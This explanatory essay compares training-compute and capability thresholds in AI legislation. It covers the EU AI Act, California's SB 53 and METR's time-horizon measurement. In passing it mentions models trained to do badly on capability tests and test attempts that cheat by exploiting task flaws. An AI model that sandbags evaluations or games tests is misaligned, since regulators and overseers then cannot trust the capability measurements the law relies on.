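# Compute Thresholds and Capability Thresholds in AI Law, and How Each Drifts over Time

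## Two kinds of threshold and two ways a fixed line can fail

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a legal threshold based on training compute can miss powerful models, and disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year fall below the threshold in California's law (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a threshold ten times lower would impose costs on small developers that large laboratories can absorb more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

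They disagree about a legal threshold, which is a set value of some property of a model or a company above which the law imposes duties. These duties, which don't apply to AI developers below the threshold, may include publishing a safety plan, reporting dangerous incidents to the state or paying for an outside audit.

A legislature could regulate AI without a numerical threshold by requiring anyone who builds dangerous AI to take reasonable care, and leaving a court to decide afterwards which systems were dangerous and what care was reasonable. Lawyers call that kind of law a standard, and a law with a fixed test a rule. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires later, when applying it. This timing matters for AI because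 a company planning a training run can work out in advance whether a numerical rule will apply to it, and an official can check the answer without first having to establish how dangerous the model is. The drawback is that the number is only a proxy for what the legislature cares about.

### What the lines measure

An input-based threshold is a cutoff based on what went into a model. In AI law the input is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second.

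For language models of the usual design there is a rule of thumb, which Jared Kaplan, McCandlish (the same one) and colleagues gave in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Take the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Multiply by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, and then by six. The six comes from about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to run a token through the model, plus roughly four more operations to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

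6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That total lies between the two main figures in current law, 10^25 and 10^26. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, roughly typical of data-center chips in 2023, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months. The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, but developers now train models further after that run, so a law also has to specify whether the later training counts.

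A capability-based threshold is set by what a system can do when tested. Companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, for instance, grades its models against "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and that it classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. A more general measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. None of the laws described below uses a time horizon as its threshold.

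### Under-inclusion, over-inclusion and drift

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is the standard philosophical account of how legal and other rules fail. A rule rests on a generalization. In one of Schauer's examples, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy customers. The ban doesn't keep out a person who is just as annoying, and it excludes a quiet guide dog that would bother nobody.

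A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose would cover, and over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover. In Schauer's view, neither error shows that a rule is badly drafted, since any rule that generalizes will produce some of both. A restaurant that made an exception whenever its dog ban gave the wrong result would in effect be turning away whatever is annoying, and would no longer have a rule about dogs. So a handful of misclassified AI models is no great objection to a threshold, which should be judged by how many models it misclassifies and how much harm each mistake does.

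Counting a threshold's mistakes requires knowing the law's purpose, and the purpose of AI laws is less settled than it looks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request and on which the state's law builds, aims both to support innovation at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) and to address substantial risks. An under-inclusive threshold leaves some of those risks unaddressed, while an over-inclusive one burdens innovation without reducing them.

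The word "risks" is ambiguous in a second way. If the purpose is to guard against a particular danger, such as a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, then the law should cover a hundred cheap products that can give that help, however ordinary they have become. But the purpose may instead be to watch new models closely because their novelty makes their risks hard to predict, which is why, according to Rijo, policymakers wanted the term "frontier model". In that case, there is much less reason to treat the same hundred products specially once people have studied and used them for a few years, and a law that still covers them all is over-inclusive.

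Drift is a change in what a fixed legal threshold covers, caused by changes in the technology. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) describes the general problem. It counts obsolescence among the costs of precise rules, because a rule tied to particular facts becomes outdated as those facts change, while a looser standard mostly does not.

Suppose ten AI models are on the market, and a law meant to cover the dangerous ones applies to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

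| Situation | Dangerous, above the line | Dangerous, below the line | Harmless, above the line | Harmless, below the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the law passes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Good fit |
| Later, if dangerous models need less compute | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Under-inclusion |
| Later, if harmless products use more compute | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Over-inclusion |
| Later, if both things happen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Both errors at once |

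In the second and third rows, a new number might fix the law. If the four harmless models in the second row all used less compute than the three dangerous models that the line misses, the legislature could lower the line to catch those three and no harmless ones. In the last row, no number can sort the ten models correctly. At least one dangerous model lies below the line and at least one harmless model lies above it, so any line low enough to cover the dangerous model also covers the harmless one. The legislature then has to measure something other than compute, add a second test, or choose which error to accept.

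The same reasoning applies to a fixed capability threshold. If its purpose is to monitor the frontier, it could fit well at first but later cover ordinary products as once-rare abilities become common. It could also miss a system that is dangerous in a way the test does not detect.

McCandlish and Sacks could both be right about the facts without compute having failed as a measure. If some models a little under 10^26 are dangerous and some a little over 10^25 are harmless, a line somewhere in between could still separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Sacks's complaint is also partly a forecast of drift. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of an October post in which he predicted that a draft bill using the 10^25 figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

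### What the laws cover

The figure of 10^26 entered US federal policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these largely by ability, as broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Commerce Department was to write technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters based on their speed, at 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

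The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", and a model enters that class mainly by having high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold is therefore used as evidence of capability and does not itself define the legal category. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The Act can therefore correct both kinds of error case by case, but only if somebody notices the case and makes the argument.

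Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP line. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a lower line, 10^23 FLOP, for treating a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Rijo cites, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, in March 2023. Far fewer were above 10^26. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

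California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026; the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms the year. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

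A covered developer's duties depend on its size. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and must respect whistleblower protections. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has annual gross revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. Legislators raised the revenue figure during the bill's passage to address opponents' concerns.

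A revenue test that works this way can reduce the duties of a small company that trains a very large model, but it cannot fix under-inclusion. A company with billions in revenue whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP owes no duties under SB 53. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would instead cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

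In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and noted that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it as a narrower law after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. Such a gap can arise because a law's duties do not extend to that kind of event, in which case moving the compute threshold would not help.

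The definitions may change soon. California's Department of Technology must give the Legislature its first advice on updating them by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November 2026 Newsom's office published recommendations that go further, including baseline standards for all AI companies, but these are not law, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

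New York's RAISE Act now follows California closely. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 measured a developer's size by its spending on compute. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, uses the 10^26 line and the $500 million revenue test instead. As of December 2026, it is not yet in force. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reported that the state had opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of the start date, 1 January 2027.

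Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as a statute built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies this as the first such requirement in any state. An annual audit costs far more than an incident report, so under the Illinois law it matters more to a company near the threshold whether it falls above or below it.

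## The case for keeping a training-compute line

An annual audit is a heavy duty to base on a model's training compute, and the main defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they argue that regulators need some way to decide which general-purpose models to examine, and that no other available quantity works as well for this purpose. Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI take much the same position in a law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. So does *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published by the AI news publication Transformer the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

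### The properties claimed for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute has six useful properties. The most important, and by their own account the most disputed, is that it tracks risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text), and researchers have measured this relationship closely enough to express it as a formula called a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and will rely on it more widely.

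Each of these links is imperfect, and the errors compound. If each had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

The link from loss to capability is especially uneven. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They treat such jumps as a reason to watch the largest models, which are the most likely to have undiscovered dangerous abilities.

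The claimed correlation covers only general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler say specialized biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute, and they are unsure whether a compute line makes sense for such tools. A line at 10^25 would not cover MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that Pistillo and colleagues give as an example. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

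Developers also know a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. This matters for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

Counting is also easy, because the company already has the figures and the result is a single number. Outsiders can check that number without seeing the company's model or data. Performing 10^26 operations keeps 10,000 chips busy for most of a year, so a cloud company that rented a customer far less chip time can rule out that the customer crossed the line on its machines. The check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centers or splits the work among several providers. Transformer argues that secret training is very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This argument is more convincing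 for the most expensive runs than for one just above 10^25 operations.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the line gets a worse model, whereas a developer who wants a low score on a capability test can train the model to do badly on it. They accept that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. Pistillo and colleagues point out, however, that a developer can deliberately avoid the line by using less compute for training and more for each answer once the model is in use, and end up with an equally capable system.

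The last property is that compute rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million and of a 10^25 run at about $7 million. Both figures assume a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Universities and hobbyists are below either line, but some startups can easily raise $7 million, which is essentially Sacks's complaint about a 10^25 threshold. a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues more generally that thresholds based on model development often fail to exempt small companies. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in startups, so it has an interest in the question, but California's legislators had a similar worry. According to the California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53,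 a committee added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller startups.

The protection also weakens with time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after about seven years.

### A filter that triggers testing

Compute is a very rough guide, but defenders of attaching legal duties to it argue that crossing the line should only start an inquiry. Transformer describes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the law restricts a model only if the tests give a reason to. The essay limits the argument to what it calls "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation might, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological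 weapon. It predicts that such abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

Other fields of regulation also use thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler mention American environmental rules, under which a contaminant concentration above a set level leads to a fuller risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI companies' own safety policies use thresholds similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that these thresholds mark the point at which a model's potential risks warrant deeper inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards.

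A compute line that selects models for testing can tolerate including harmless models better than missing dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, of which five are dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $100 million. A compute line that picks out 20 models, including the dangerous five, cuts the bill to $10 million. The developers of the 15 harmless models each pay for a test that clears them, which is a limited nuisance. But if two of the five dangerous models fall below the line, nobody tests them, and the bill stays about the same.

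So the filter argument justifies over-inclusion better than under-inclusion. Testing can release a harmless model that the line caught by mistake, but it can't find a dangerous model that never reached the line. A filter should therefore be set low, with a generous margin. Transformer proposes nearly the opposite, a threshold that rises slowly so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply. Its closing note concedes that the long-run choice between raising and lowering the line is "tricky" and leaves it aside.

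The argument also works only if the law has a testing stage. The EU's AI Act comes close, because a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations of training compute can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a model above 10^26 operations stays covered even if tests find it harmless. Tests still matter there, because the committee that added the revenue threshold also amended the bill to make developers write capability thresholds into their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded them and document what they did about it.

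Heim and Koessler add that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties that depend on it should be. Reporting a model's existence fits this rule easily, but a yearly audit fits it less well unless the law adds a further test, as Illinois does by confining its audits to large developers.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked specialists how much they agreed with 98 statements. They generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

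Some critics object to the simplification itself. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute lines to the standard units of measurement that the French state imposed on varied local practices after the Revolution. The comparison draws on the scholar James Scott's account of how states simplify a complicated reality to administer it. A defender can accept most of this, since a filter is a deliberate simplification. The simplification becomes a problem when the number stays in the statute after the reason for it has gone. LawAI, the institute where Pistillo and colleagues wrote, warned in 2025 comments on California's legislation that mechanisms for updating a threshold tend to drop out of bills unless somebody champions them, and that the final draft of SB 1047 largely lacked one.

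### What goes into the count

Compute is easy to measure only if people agree on what to measure, and Pistillo and colleagues report that no agreed standard exists. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They leave out earlier test runs and everything after pre-training.

A good deal of a model's training now comes after the initial training run. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers also use existing models to write text for training other models, called synthetic data.

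Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. The scaling laws they rely on describe pre-training, and when they wrote, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. Recounting compute for every fine-tuned version of a model, often made by another company, would also be very burdensome. They knew that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggested setting the line lower to allow for this.

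The advice to count only pre-training compute is now outdated. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A count of pre-training compute alone would probably have put the two models close together. It would also give developers a reason to shift their effort to the uncounted stage. Anthropic has raised this problem about proposals to limit pre-training loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

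The EU and California both count more than pre-training, but their wording differs. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve the model before its release, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. California's law names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data would exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if the synthetic data counts.

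| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler propose | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| All of these and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because the model spends much of the computation writing attempts, many of which it never learns from. By the rule of thumb given earlier, writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from one takes about six. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from one trillion of them, the writing takes 8 × 10^24 operations and the learning 2.4 × 10^24. The total is just over 10^25, enough to cross the EU's line without any pre-training. A developer who counted only the learning would report less than a quarter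 of that. The recital also leaves open whether the count for a model trained on synthetic data should include the training of the model that wrote the data.

SB 1047 had a rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations became a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less remained a derivative of the original. Such a rule spares small companies from recounting the compute for every version, but it adds another number that can become outdated.

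Heim and Koessler were not much concerned about the exact method, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and a small discrepancy would soon stop mattering. That reasoning is fair for a model far above the line, but less reassuring when many important models sit near or below it.

### Who would have to run the tests

An alternative to a compute threshold is to test models for dangerous abilities. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should consider a system's actual risks regardless of how much computation went into it. Transformer argues that someone would then have to test every new model. Large laboratories could afford this, but many startups could not, and most of the thousands of evaluations would be of models that nobody had reason to fear.

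Heim and Koessler add that capability tests are hard to do well. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a failed attempt to draw out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A regulator who wanted to check a company's results might have to repeat the tests.

This reply succeeds against a law that would make every developer pay for a thorough evaluation, but it doesn't show that the first filter has to be compute. A public body could give each new model a short, cheap test and demand a full evaluation only of the high scorers, which would spare small companies most of the cost. Heim and Koessler's best answer is that the easiest tests to run may also be the easiest to cheat on. Transformer's best answer is that the usual alternatives to compute, such as the number of users, are worse guides to capability, and that many of them become available only after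 release, when the harm may already have happened.

The reply's weaker point is its assumption that models below the line are foreseeably safe. Transformer anticipated part of the problem when discussing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and suggested also counting reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses to answer. But counting reinforcement learning doesn't fix the problem with the 10^26 line. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models already includes reinforcement learning. Some of the models below the line had still advanced the frontier.

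Transformer also suggests covering any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. An early version of SB 1047 had such a clause. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* recounts that amendments removed it and instead required that a model exceed 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The clause would have caught more of the dangerous models, but a developer below the line would have had to test its model to know whether it matched those above, and sparing small developers that work was the main reason for having a compute line.

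A lower line avoids that difficulty, and its burden is easy to exaggerate. Epoch AI counted only 12 developers with models at or above 10^25 as of June 2025. Requiring a dozen companies to evaluate their models is much less demanding than requiring tests of every model, so the argument about burdens on startups supports having a compute filter more than it supports keeping that filter at 10^26.

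## The case for a line on measured capability

Even under a lower compute threshold, a developer could make a model more capable while adding few of the operations the law counts. The developer could use better algorithms, train a small model to copy a large one, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A capability threshold would cover any model that passes a test, regardless of how its developer made it capable enough to pass.

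Testing capability directly could be much more accurate. In the earlier illustration, compute and risk were joined by three links, each with a correlation of 0.8, so the correlation between compute and risk was about 0.51. Testing capability directly skips the first two links. On those invented figures, a capability test would predict risk less well than compute does only if the correlation between its scores and models' real capability were below 0.64.

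Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call capability thresholds more precise. They would use capability thresholds alongside compute to determine which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt.

### What a compute count leaves out

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Some of the evidence came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In about two years, the best scores there for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from roughly 39% to 77%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters.

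The two models are closer in compute than in size, because the smaller one was trained on more text. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon is 22 times larger but used about five times as much compute. Anyone who used compute to find the more capable model would still choose Falcon over the more capable Llama.

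Hooker also lists ways to improve a model after training, such as giving it search tools, feeding it whole books at once, or having it try a problem several times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, and its user can recognize a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), with no change in the model's training compute.

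The Biden executive order's separate line for biological models could catch low-risk models and miss dangerous ones. Hooker notes that xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, exceeded the 10^23 line about sixfold without appearing any more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that line by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, which would leave the model subject only to the general line, a thousand times higher.

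Hooker also argues that to choose between 10^25 and 10^26, a legislature needs to know which abilities appear at each scale. That is hard to predict because capability doesn't improve evenly as loss falls, and Hooker found no justification for either number in the policies that use them. A legislature that sets a capability line has to decide which abilities worry it, but it doesn't have to guess how much compute will produce them.

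One objection to compute thresholds also applies to capability thresholds. Hooker points out that a compute threshold treats two models with equal training compute the same, even if only one has had safety training. A capability test run with safeguards off would also put both models in the same class.

Critics later had a clearer case with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Together with more computation per answer, it raised the score on a set of very hard science questions from 48% to 77%. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations received less than 10% more training,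 it would still be below the EU's line.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", can save far more compute. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student.

If better pre-training algorithms were the only change, legislators could keep up by occasionally lowering the compute threshold. Epoch AI doubts that this will be enough, because developers keep adding new stages to training and nobody has a good estimate of how much capability each stage yields per operation. A compute threshold may also speed up the decline in compute needed for a given capability, because, as Hyperdimensional argues, it gives developers another reason to use less compute. A capability threshold doesn't give them that reason,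 although it rewards a developer whose model looks weaker than it is.

Not all of these critics want to replace the compute threshold with a fixed capability threshold. Hooker recommends ranking models each year on an index of several measures and examining the top 5 to 10%, so the cutoff would move. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first where companies use the most compute, and still considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine. Their evidence therefore supports measuring capability more than it supports fixing a particular level of capability in a statute.

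### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, make poor legal thresholds because new models soon solve nearly all the problems, and there is no obvious way to compare 90% on one benchmark with 60% on another. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed a common unit, the time people take to complete a task, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

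The researchers began with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data between two formats, and write a script that does the conversion.

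The researchers then timed people doing the tasks. Most were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On the main set of tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

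Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. The models ran inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model issue commands, see the results and carry on. The researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure, so an attempt that completed most of a long task usually counted as a failure.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results, to predict its chance of success from the length of the task:

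p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human expert needs. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight.

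The method works only if the time a task takes humans is related to how difficult it is for a machine. In these tests the relationship was strong. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded at a task.

### How far apart the 50% and 80% horizons lie

With natural logarithms, the same formula gives odds of success of (h/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

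Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, and at that value the formula reduces to p = h / (h + t). For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, it gives these predictions:

| Time a human expert needs | Calculation | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
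| 5 minutes | 60 / 65 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 60 / 75 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 60 / 120 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 60 / 300 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 60 / 540 | 11% |

This model has a one-hour horizon at 50% and a 15-minute horizon at 80%. At 99%, its horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR's page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

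The choice of success rate can also change which model the law covers. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7, while model B has a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 1. A's 80% horizon is then 33 minutes, and B's is 45 minutes. A line at three and a half hours with 50% success would cover only A, while a line at 40 minutes with 80% success would cover only B. The 50% figure is more relevant if the concern is an attacker who can retry until something works, and the 80% figure is the better guide for an AI system that has to act correctly the first time.

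METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, by how long they take people, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Readers often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work on its own. Even for tasks close to a system's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

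### What a statute would have to fix

A rule covering "any model with a time horizon above eight hours" is incomplete, because the same model can fall on either side of the line depending on details the rule doesn't specify. METR has had to settle these details for research, and a legislature or agency would have to do the same for law.

| Choice | METR's practice | What the law would have to decide |
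|---|---|---|
| Task set | Over 100 tasks, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, many of them private | Which abilities count, who may see the tasks and who replaces old ones |
| Human timing | Skilled contractors who are new to the task | Whose working time sets a task's length |
| Success rate | Both 50% and 80% | Which percentage |
| Software around the model | A scaffold that METR picks after trials on practice tasks | One standard scaffold, or the best that anyone has |
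| Spending limit | A cap on tokens and time for each attempt | How large the cap is, and in what unit |
| Attempts and cheating | Six attempts per task, with people reviewing suspected cheating | How to score an attempt that exploits a flaw in the task |
| Tester | METR, on the models it has capacity for | The developer, a licensed auditor or an agency |
| Date of the test | Whenever METR has access | Before internal use, before release or after each update |
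| Margin of error | A range around each estimate | Whether the estimate or the bottom of the range must cross the line |

A law that draws its line at four-hour tasks needs to specify whose working time it means. When METR gave outside contractors some real repair jobs on its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor four hours could therefore take a maintainer only 13 to 48 minutes.

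The spending limit deserves as much care, because a model with a bigger budget can do better at the same tasks, as the example of ten attempts shows. A limit in dollars would itself drift. As computing gets cheaper, each dollar buys more attempts, so a model could cross the line even though neither had changed. A limit in tokens avoids that problem but favors models that write concisely.

METR's tests involve about 1,000 attempts per model and take at least one to two weeks. A large training run takes months, so testing before release looks practical for the leading developers. Duties that apply during training would still have to be based on a forecast of capability or on compute.

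Somebody also has to keep the test up to date. METR has enlarged its task set since 2025, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published figures. A statute that named the 2025 version would keep that version's faults. If the statute instead adopted METR's figures as they are revised, a correction by a private nonprofit could immediately bring a company under the law.

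The usual answer is to let an agency set the details by regulation. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this has become harder to do quickly in the United States. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A statute that uses a capability line would be better if it expressly allowed the agency to choose and revise the test.

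Compute thresholds need definitions too, as the dispute over synthetic data shows. But once a law says which operations count, anyone who counts them honestly should reach nearly the same total. Testers acting in good faith could still get different time horizons for the same model because one of them found a better scaffold.

### Capability lines in laws, proposals and company policies

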